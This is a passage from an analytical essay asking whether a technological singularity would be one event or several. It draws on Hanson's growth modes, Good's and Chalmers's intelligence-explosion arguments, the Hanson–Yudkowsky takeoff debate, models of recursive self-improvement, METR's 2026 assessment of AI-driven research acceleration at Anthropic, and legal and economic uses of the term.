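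### One date for every kind of growth?

The best argument from these models for a single event is that growing quantities can drive one another. In Kremer's equations, population and technology become infinite at the same time, because neither can do so without the other. Johansen and Sornette use this kind of connection to explain why their best fits for population and the Dow Jones index gave almost the same date, 2056 and 2053. If all the important quantities are connected in this way, they should reach a single singularity together.

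These models predict a singularity only if the relationships they assume last until the predicted date, and the one between output and population has already failed. The population growth rate has halved since the late 1960s, whereas world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so a curve fitted to population now predicts a very different future from one fitted to output. Even for output alone, the date depends on the choice of curve. Hanson found that a few successive periods of exponential growth, which never reach infinity, fitted the long-run record better than a hyperbola.

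None of the curves that produced a calendar date includes a variable for intelligence. The population formula reaches infinity in 2026 whether or not computers exist, and world output could rise sharply or collapse without superhuman intelligence. Solomonoff's model does include thinking machines, but its timeline starts when they match human researchers, so it can't predict when that will happen.

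## Have there been singularities before?

Robin Hanson describes history as a few long periods of exponential growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson (2008) called the changes from hunting to farming and from farming to industry singularities, so the next one would be at least the third. His definition of a singularity, "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" followed by uneven and very rapid change, doesn't mention superhuman minds.

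### Three growth modes in two million years

A *growth mode* is Hanson's term for a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson looked for such modes in world output since two million BCE. Nobody measured output for most of that time, but the economic historian Brad DeLong had inferred it from population, since income per person stayed near subsistence until recently. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with genetic estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million by about 750,000 BCE. This gave him 54 data points.

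He first modelled output as the sum of four exponential curves, each growing faster than the last. Such a sum can speed up abruptly even though none of its parts does. Suppose an economy doubles every 900 years and contains a new sector, a thousandth of its size, that doubles every 15. The new sector catches up in about 150 years, but it stays less than a tenth the size of the old economy for the first hundred, so it adds little to total output for a century before making it rise rapidly.

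His preferred model has only three curves. It combines an old part x and a new part y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a sets how sharp the changeover is. When a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A higher value makes the changeover more sudden, and a value near zero spreads it over a long time.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
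| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold |

The best value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson suggests that farming replaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology often improved farms.

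In Hanson's model, the world economy doubles every 6.3 years once the industrial transition is complete. It has never doubled that quickly, and the actual doubling time when Hanson wrote was about 15 years. In 2020, when the model's old and new parts are equal, its growth rate is halfway between those of farming and industry, so output doubles every 12.5 years. Real world output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, so growth has been slower than in the model.

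Both of Hanson's models fitted the data much better than the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Their average errors were 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the hyperbola. But each of his models has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola like von Foerster's has three, and extra parameters nearly always improve a fit.

### A doubling every two weeks

Hanson then assumed that the next transition would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, by 246 gives a doubling time of nine days, and dividing it by 144 gives sixteen days. Even at the slower pace, output would grow by a factor of more than seven million in a year.

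His IEEE Spectrum article reaches a similar result, that the economy would soon double in "a week to a month", but its figures don't support this. A speed-up of 60 to 250 times and a present doubling time of 15 years give a new doubling time of three weeks to three months.

To estimate when the next transition might come, Hanson counted how often output had doubled in each mode. It doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming, and it has already doubled more than nine times under industry. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. Hanson also considered an earlier era, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about 16 times. If industry lasts for that many doublings, the next mode would arrive in 2072.

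The forecast depends heavily on the model. With four curves instead of three, the next doubling time could be from about 18 days to four years. Hanson (1998), *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email announcing an early version of the work, gave a range of one month to four years.

Three modes provide only two speed-ups, which is very little evidence about a third. If speed-ups are independent draws from the same distribution, as Hanson assumes, the next is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three. The next doubling time therefore has only a one-in-three chance of falling between nine and sixteen days, the range implied by the two earlier speed-ups, even if his assumption is right and another transition comes.

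We can also try the method on the last transition, from farming to industry. An economist in 1700 would have known of only one speed-up, the 246-fold one from hunting to farming, and would have predicted that the economy would next double every 3.7 years. Hunting had lasted 8.9 doublings, and if farming lasted as many, the faster growth would begin after the year 3200. The economist would have been right to expect an enormous acceleration, but the predicted growth was about four times as fast as any sustained so far, and the predicted date was more than a thousand years too late.

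Hanson ran a more favourable test, fitting his models to data that stopped in 1900. The four-curve model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the takeover by industry forty years too late. However, the industrial transition was well under way by 1900, so the models only had to forecast the rest of it, not foresee a new one.

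The 246-fold speed-up is uncertain. *WEEK 2* (DeLong, 2026), a set of notes for an economic history course, starts with 10,000 foragers only 75,000 years ago. If they grew to Hanson's figure of four million at the start of farming, their population doubled about every 7,500 years, and growth under farming was only eight times as fast. An eightfold speed-up from a doubling time of 6.3 years gives one of about nine months. But if those 10,000 foragers had survived a population crash, part of the later growth was recovery, and Hanson's average over a longer period may be fairer.

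Hanson's confidence has varied, and his more cautious wording suits the evidence better. In May 2000 he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that the economy would probably change dramatically within a century. By December, in the abstract of the paper's final version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode. He later complained on his blog that the magazine had made his opening too bold. His last draft said a discontinuity "may" come and would be just as dramatic as the earlier ones, but the printed version said he expected one and that it would be more dramatic.

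### Steps or one long acceleration?

If growth has accelerated smoothly throughout history, farming and industry are just names for parts of a single process, and there are no separate transitions to count. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky accepts either this reading or one with separate transitions. The only point he considers undisputed is that the modern phase is much shorter and faster than the two before it.

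The early data are too poor to settle the question. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. DeLong used the same figures, so Hanson's farming mode depends on them too. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), background research for *What We Owe the Future*, compared six population datasets and described the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work".

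Garfinkel found clear evidence that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but almost none that this continued an older acceleration. When he fitted the equation x' = gx^φ to population data from before 1700, he got a φ between about 0.8 and 1.5, a range that includes both exponential growth (φ = 1) and growth that reaches infinity in finite time (φ > 1). He gave even this result little weight because the data were so bad.

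The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended smooth acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's post. His best evidence was a calculation about population growth between the two revolutions. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up well before the Industrial Revolution. But Christiano conceded that an error in the population estimate for the year 0 could undo this argument. If population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is much more believable.

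Christiano also objected that three exponentials need more adjustable parameters and fit "terribly" after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel replied that a messy changeover lasting several centuries would not necessarily look like two exponentials added together. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas may also have given the Old World a one-off boost.

Garfinkel favours steps partly because the three kinds of society worked so differently. Nomadic foragers could accumulate little capital. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for most of their energy, while industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a sudden step less likely unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel offered the historian Robert Allen's account of how such changes could be linked, in which trade raised English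 wages, and high wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. He still rated smooth acceleration and a distinct transition as about equally plausible.

Christiano's objection is weaker against the farming transition. He accepted that growth could jump once people grew more food than they found, which fits Hanson's model of a fast-growing sector inside a slow-growing economy. Farming therefore has the simplest explanation of the transitions, but also the worst data. The data for industry are much better, but Hanson's model spreads that transition over centuries, which makes a gradual step hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration.

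A series of steps could also end in a single explosion. Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's post, said that growth may well be episodic, though he knew of no simple theory that produced the episodes. But he pointed out that if Hanson's pattern continued, another revolution could follow the next one within days, and the economy might then double in seconds. If every mode lasted ten doublings and was 144 times as fast as the one before, the next mode would last 160 days, the one after that 27 hours and the third 11 minutes. Infinitely many modes would fit into about 161 days, so the future transitions would be practically a single event, unlike the past ones, which were thousands of years apart.

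In a 1999 email, Hanson called it "presumptuous" to project dozens of faster growth modes, but thought it probably safe to project one or two. He expected growth at such speeds to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

### Precedents that don't depend on growth rates

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a blog post of 28 November, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) wrote, "The Singularity has happened; we call it 'the industrial revolution'". He added that it was over by the end of 1918. He made this claim without fitting any curves, and introduced the post as a "semi-crank pet notion". In physics, our past light cone is the set of all events that could already have affected us.

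Shalizi finds each of the usual features of the singularity in the nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially but unpredictably, people's lives and minds changed profoundly, and old limits of distance and time disappeared. People embraced the fusion of humanity and machines. Markets and bureaucracies became vast, inhuman systems for processing information and kept expanding into more of the world.

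Shalizi's list shows that much of the language about the singularity also describes a period historians already know well. But the match depends on leaving out superhuman intelligence, and he says that these systems "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Damien Sullivan had gone further in 1998 by treating companies as superhuman minds.

Shalizi's singularity is also a single event, but an earlier one than most people expect. DeLong, who reprinted the post, divides the same history into two stages: the British Industrial Revolution, which opened up possibilities between 1750 and 1870, and the period from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns of modern life. Hanson's four-curve model similarly has two industrial modes, one that began to dominate in 1730 and another in 1903. Hanson found the earlier one hard to interpret and suspected it merely smoothed the model's transition.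 So people who agree that industry brought a singularity may still disagree about whether it brought one or two.

Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen looked for precedents in biology and pointed to metasystem transitions, such as the joining of single cells into animals. Sandberg also counts the evolution of self-replication and of sexual reproduction. In such a transition, the new level of control at first does little more than coordinate the parts. The parts then specialise, the control becomes more effective, and the parts often come to depend on the whole. A cell in an animal's body, for instance, usually can't live alone.

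This pattern fits firms, states and computer networks, but perhaps too easily. Sandberg points out that the transition is undefined without a detailed model of the parts. We can't count past transitions or test whether another is due until we decide how much control makes a new level.

Heylighen argues that people solve problems faster when they can find and improve one another's solutions in a shared medium, such as writing or a network. According to Sandberg, he compares this process to Korotayev's model of population growth. In that model, as in Kremer's, population and technology drive each other and growth is hyperbolic. Heylighen expects these trends to produce a global superorganism fairly soon. He thus accepts that there were several transitions in the past, but expects the next to be the culmination of one accelerating process.

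### What must a precedent share?

Human minds brought about both farming and industry, so neither was a singularity by Vinge's criterion of superhuman intelligence. On his view, the best precedent is the origin of humans, whose minds far exceed those of other animals. A commenter on Hanson's blog similarly argued for counting this as the only earlier singularity, since it added the exchange of thoughts in words to the exchange of DNA. In Hanson's scheme, this is the change from growth in brain size to growth in human output, which was about 150 times as fast. He includes this change only for reference, because brain size and output aren't the same kind of quantity.

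Another question is what "singularity" adds when historians already speak of agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson uses the word more narrowly. By his account, fire, writing and computers were great innovations, but none changed the growth rate of the whole economy as farming and industry did. The term "growth mode" already expresses this distinction, though. "Singularity" also suggests that farming and industry were the same kind of event as the arrival of superhuman machines, and their growth rates alone can't establish that.

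Sullivan described a case in which life becomes incomprehensible without much economic growth. If people dissolved into a shared pool of thinking abilities, no novelist could imagine their lives, yet an economist might record only a modest rise in output. Vinge could call that a singularity, but Hanson could not. The reverse would be true if ordinary people found a way to make the economy double every month.

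A past transition therefore deserves the same name as a future one only if it shares the feature the speaker is trying to predict. Farming and industry are precedents for a lasting rise in the growth rate of the whole economy. They are much weaker evidence about whether people would understand or control what came next, because people still made the decisions in those transitions. They are also not reliable precedents for better lives. DeLong notes that people who gave up hunting and gathering for grain became shorter, sicker and more unequal, while total output grew faster than ever before.

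## Would a transition driven by AI be one event or several?

In the transitions to farming and industry, people did all the inventing. I. J. Good argued that machines could take over the inventing too, and his argument is the main reason people expect a transition driven by AI to be a single, very fast event. He set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and it has five steps:

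1. An *ultraintelligent* machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

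These steps assume a single machine, a single feedback loop and a single threshold. Good writes about the first ultraintelligent machine as if no rival came close to it. His loop includes only design and leaves out the factories, chips and money needed to build what is designed. His threshold is superiority at every intellectual activity, although step 3 requires superiority at only one. A machine that designed computers better than any engineer but wrote bad poetry could start the loop, perhaps long before anyone built the machine in step 1. Good also considers only machines, whereas Vinge's four routes include networks and improved human brains.

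Good doesn't give enough support for step 4. A machine that can design a better one might take ten years to do so, or each new machine might be a smaller improvement than the last.

### Smarter, faster or more numerous

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument using three thresholds. *AI* is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and *AI+* is more intelligent than any human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allows decades for each step, from AI to AI+ and from AI+ to AI++, though he thinks it would be reasonable to expect each within years. He adds that a system well below the human level could in principle start the loop if it happened to be good at improving itself.

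The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it could fail, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent and so on. Even infinitely many generations would then leave intelligence only about 21 per cent above its starting point.

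Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, in which machines design faster processors and then run on them. Either could happen without the other. Suppose each generation of machines takes two years to design the next, which is 10 per cent more intelligent. If their speed never changes, the machines take 49 generations, or 98 years, to reach a hundred times the original intelligence. If each generation also thinks twice as fast as the last, as in the loop Yudkowsky sketched, they reach the same level in less than four years. People would experience the first case as a century of steady progress and the second as a sudden event.

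A speed explosion alone would produce only what Vinge called weakly superhuman minds. Solomonoff's model describes what Chalmers calls a *population explosion* of machine researchers, which cheaper chips could cause even if none of the researchers became smarter or faster.

Some people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers restates the argument without assuming that it is. He needs only some capacity, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same capacity. An explosion in programming ability would extend to every other ability only if all of them were correlated with it, and he finds such a correlation more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

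### One laboratory or the whole economy

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether an AI takeoff would be local. Yudkowsky expected that it would. He thought one project's AI could improve itself until it was far more capable than anything else in the world, and that this would take weeks or hours instead of years or decades. Hanson expected the growth to be spread across the economy, as it was with farming and industry. In his view a capable mind needs an enormous stock of knowledge and tools, which many organisations would build up piece by piece and then sell or copy, so a team working alone would have to outproduce all of them.

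Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about how much a few good ideas could achieve. Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, yet humans can do vastly more. He concluded that a few insights into the design of minds might be enough to produce a large gain in ability. Hanson thought such insights mattered less than accumulated content.

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which has a section on local and distributed explosions. He asked why the most advanced country doesn't pull further and further ahead of the others, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders, so poorer countries can import it cheaply and catch up. Our ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool.

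A local takeoff, in which one project gets far ahead of the rest, requires discoveries that don't leak and growth that is faster than exponential. Suppose two projects keep all their discoveries to themselves, and one starts at a level of 1 and the other at 0.9. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader will always be 11 per cent ahead. But if both follow the hyperbolic equation x' = 0.02x², the leader reaches 50 in year 49, when its rival has reached only 7.6. If discoveries leaked freely, all the projects would advance together, even with hyperbolic growth.

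### Software, chips and factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), researchers at the organisation Forethought, divide Good's loop into three. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data that produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build more chips and more factories. The table gives their estimates. *Effective compute* is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

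| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone makes progress accelerate | Chance in combination with the loops above it | Growth in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to put new designs into production | 65% | 75% | A further 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | A further 10⁵-fold on Earth |

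Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the software loop first, then chip design, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate all the data they need to automate it. Chip designers often pass on their skills from master to apprentice, which leaves less for an AI to learn from. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been slow to improve.

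They derive three possible explosions from the loops. A *software explosion* needs only the first loop, an *AI-technology explosion* needs the software and chip design loops, and a *full-stack explosion* needs all three. They say all three explosions could happen in order, or just one or two, or none.

If adding a loop never stops an acceleration, their percentages imply a 50 per cent chance that progress accelerates on software alone, a 25 per cent chance that it does so only after AI takes over chip design, a 15 per cent chance that it does so only after robots build the factories, and a 10 per cent chance that it never accelerates. These estimates are for what happens after full automation, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

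Davidson and colleagues call their choice of three loops "somewhat arbitrary", and they set no minimum speed for an explosion. They could have split the software loop into training new models, which takes months, and fine-tuning existing ones, which takes much less time. We therefore can't tell how many explosions to expect just by counting loops.

### A society instead of one mind

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers on a Google team, reject Good's picture of a single machine. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they call the idea of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong" and argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as they lived in larger groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing,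 law and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond a single lifetime. Sumerian grain accounting worked even though the scribes who kept the accounts did not understand their role in the economy.

They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. An agent with a hard problem can already copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. They think intelligence would then grow "like a city".

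Evans and colleagues draw their experimental evidence from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They report that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce text that resembles an argument among several people who question and correct one another. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, the models became more accurate. Models that were rewarded only for correct answers also developed more of it.

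This shows that something like debate helps a model to reason, but the debate takes place inside one model, so we can't tell from the result whether a society of separate systems would outperform one large system. The result is also consistent with Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with very many processes running at once (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

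A transition can also involve many minds and still be a single event. If a company replaces a million running copies of one model with a better version on the same day, a million agents improve together. The social account is a better argument for a gradual transition than for several transitions, because people take time to build the courts, markets and other institutions that large groups need.

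### When a loop runs away

A loop runs away only if it is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

A' = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. L is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives A's growth rate, L^λ · A^(−β). If a fixed number of people do the research, L stays the same and growth slows as A rises.

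Now suppose AI does the research, and research effort rises in proportion to the quality of the software. Then L can be replaced by A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which gives the following pattern:

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Total time for all doublings, if the first takes a year |
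|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3.4 years |
| 0.1 | 93% | 15 years |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 145 years |
| 0 | 100% | No limit |
| −0.1 | 107% | No limit |

A runaway in this sense can accelerate very slowly. When λ − β is 0.1, software becomes a thousand times better in about seven and a half years, and by then progress is only twice as fast as it was at the start. People at the time would have trouble telling whether a runaway was happening or when it had begun.

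Nobody knows whether λ is greater than β. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of cognitive effort yields 1.2 doublings of software quality. This number is λ divided by β, which must be above 1 for a runaway, but the estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6.

Cunningham and colleagues extend the model to several loops. They calculate each loop's strength by multiplying the *elasticities* around it, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. In their simpler models, if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1, the result is a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed.

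In a fuller version, better AI also earns money, which buys more chips and data. The process again runs away if the terms add up to more than 1. If AI research contributed 0.6 and two economic loops contributed 0.3 and 0.2, the total would be 1.1, so the three loops would run away together even though none would alone.

The same paper shows how one loop could produce several bursts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Progress would surge and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call these bursts "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others.

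They also reply to Good that an intelligence explosion might not follow even if machines could do all AI research, because ideas could get harder to find too quickly or a shortage of chips, data or experiments could hold up the work.

### Measuring the loop in 2026

To estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. They assumed algorithms had been getting three times as efficient each year while research effort also tripled, so each doubling of effort produced one doubling of efficiency. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must in turn roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15 per cent for each point.

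They then compared this threshold with the record of the AI company Anthropic. Its model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025. Over that period, the company's engineers went from getting little clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. This is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, well short of the threshold, which would have required productivity to rise about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high.

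The conclusion depends on an uncertain estimate of how fast algorithms improve. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 estimate for one stage of training, but the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent gain. Two of the researchers who wrote the paper called their figures "very loose" in a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

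METR then examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees, between 12 August and 29 October. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this amounts to two years of earlier progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

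METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores implied, which would exaggerate the recent improvement, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

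Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The technology writer Ramez Naam had already questioned the company's internal scores. When he converted the score of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public index, its advance looked less impressive. Before METR's report, Todd also wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress very much.

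Anthropic's measures show much larger gains for individuals than for the company as a whole. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before its coding agent appeared, and that each person produces about eight times as much code. In informal polls in October, employees said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, but even if they were right, overall progress could still have only doubled. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast.

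OpenAI has published similar figures, but they measure how much its researchers use AI, not how much the researchers gain from it. A chart posted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day by late August.

The pace of progress can double without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. Davidson and colleagues expect progress to jump when AI first takes over research, then slow again if the feedback loop is weak. METR compared two periods in which computing power kept growing, but a self-sustaining acceleration has to continue when such inputs are fixed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, nevertheless says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck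 that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this finding and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study.

The evidence against Good's single threshold is stronger. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and that its fully autonomous contributions are still secondary. If METR is even roughly right, the loop is already speeding up research without a machine that surpasses people at everything. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research might accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

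### Separate events or stages of one?

Two accelerations are stages of one transition if the earlier one causes the later one and growth doesn't return to normal in between. By this test, accelerations in software and chip design are probably stages of one transition. Chip designers could use better AI as soon as it existed, and new chips would take months to arrive, not decades. Davidson and colleagues add that better chips would allow further software improvements even after the software feedback loop had slowed.

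Factories are a less certain case. If software reached its limits within a year or two and capable robots were still twenty years away, a long period of ordinary growth would separate two bursts of progress, and it would be reasonable to call them two events. But if better AI quickly solved the remaining problems in robotics, the gap might be only the few years it takes to build factories, and historians would probably describe a single transition.

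The number of accelerations also depends on how strong the feedback loops are. If each can run away by itself, software could surge and level off before chip design does, and factories could follow later. But if all three are too weak to run away alone, there is only one explosion, which starts once they work together. Someone who doubts that software alone can run away therefore has more reason to expect a single event, though a later and slower one than Good's argument implies.

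A transition could also come at different times in different places. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, the methods would work elsewhere, as Hanson would expect, but a company can also keep them secret for a while, as Yudkowsky's local takeoff requires. A six-month lead stays the same length under exponential growth, and the laboratories pass through the same stages one after another, but if growth is hyperbolic, the first laboratory could be far beyond the others before they reach the stage it has just left.

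## Can a single field have its own singularity?

If rival laboratories can pass through a transition at different times, different fields of work might too. In 2012, Eden and his co-authors asked whether a single activity, such as playing chess or driving a car, could have a singularity. People now use the word for law, the economy, ageing and mathematics. To compare these uses, we can ask whether progress in the field speeds up further progress, whether the field has a runaway process, and whether the models that experts relied on stop working.

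Chess shows that a field can have a feedback loop without runaway improvement. A program that learns by playing against itself faces stronger opposition as it improves, which helps it improve further. But no program can do better than perfect play, and the best ones now mostly draw with one another.

### Certainty in law

Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, introduced the *legal singularity* in *The Path of the Law* (2016). He expects more data and better methods of inference to remove nearly all uncertainty about the law. Today, a company that hires a driver may not know until somebody sues whether a court would treat her as an employee or a contractor. After the legal singularity, both sides would use software to learn the answer in advance, and lawmakers would use similar tools to fill the gaps in statutes.

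Suppose software predicts 90 per cent of disputed cases correctly, and each new version halves the errors. The next three versions get 95, 97.5 and 98.75 per cent right. Each improvement is half as large as the one before, and the total can never pass 100, so this kind of progress is closer to reaching an end point than to runaway growth.

The feedback loop might work in reverse, because people who know how a case would end usually settle it. Courts would then decide fewer cases, and the software would have fewer new examples to learn from. A legislature can also make outcomes uncertain again by changing the law. The legal scholars Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou doubt that computation can capture law at all, because legal concepts have to adapt as society changes.

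Alarie's singularity would still make old models of legal work fail in one respect, because much of what lawyers do depends on uncertainty about who would win. But it makes court decisions easier to predict, unlike Vinge's singularity, which makes the future harder to predict.

### Two economic singularities

The writer Calum Chace uses *economic singularity* for the point at which most people become unemployable because machines can do any paid work better and more cheaply. This is close to the "true technological unemployment" that Vinge listed among the symptoms of an approaching singularity. An economic singularity does not require a feedback loop or runaway change. If machines took over 2 per cent of today's jobs each year and no new ones replaced them, more than half would be gone after 26 years without any acceleration. But economic models would still fail, because wages, income tax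 and pensions all depend on most adults being able to sell their labour.

The economist William Nordhaus uses the same term for an acceleration in growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (working paper 2015, journal version 2021), he asks what happens as computing gets cheaper and replaces other inputs. The answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms switch between inputs when relative prices change. The table shows an economy with one unit of labour and a growing amount of computing.

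| Units of computing | Output, elasticity 2 | Computing's share of income | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Computing's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 100 | 121 | 91% | 0.99 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10,201 | 99% | 0.9999 | 0.01% |

When the elasticity is 2, computing can do almost all the work, so output grows nearly in proportion to it. That output can buy more computing, so growth speeds up as the technology improves. When the elasticity is 0.5, labour becomes a bottleneck, and even unlimited computing can only double output.

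The two economies differ in measurable ways long before growth explodes, and Nordhaus looked for these differences, mainly in American data from after the Second World War. If consumers and firms switch easily to the goods and equipment whose prices fall fastest, they should spend a growing share of their money on them. Capital should also take a growing share of income, and productivity growth should rise.

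Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. Consumers had not generally shifted their spending towards the goods that were getting cheaper fastest, and productivity growth had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that the singularity would come no earlier than about the end of the century.

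The 2021 version reached the same conclusion, but its data predate the language models of the 2020s. The elasticity can change, because it measures what computers could replace in the years the data cover. A machine that can do an accountant's whole job substitutes for labour much more easily than a spreadsheet does. Nordhaus's tests therefore show that the economy was not close to a singularity when he ran them. They are weaker evidence about later decades, though anyone can repeat them with new data.

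### The Methuselarity

In 2008 the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey coined the word *Methuselarity*, after the biblical Methuselah, who lived 969 years. He regards ageing as the build-up of many kinds of damage, which he expects doctors to learn to repair one at a time. At some point, he argues, treatments will improve fast enough to add at least a year to people's remaining lives for every year that passes.

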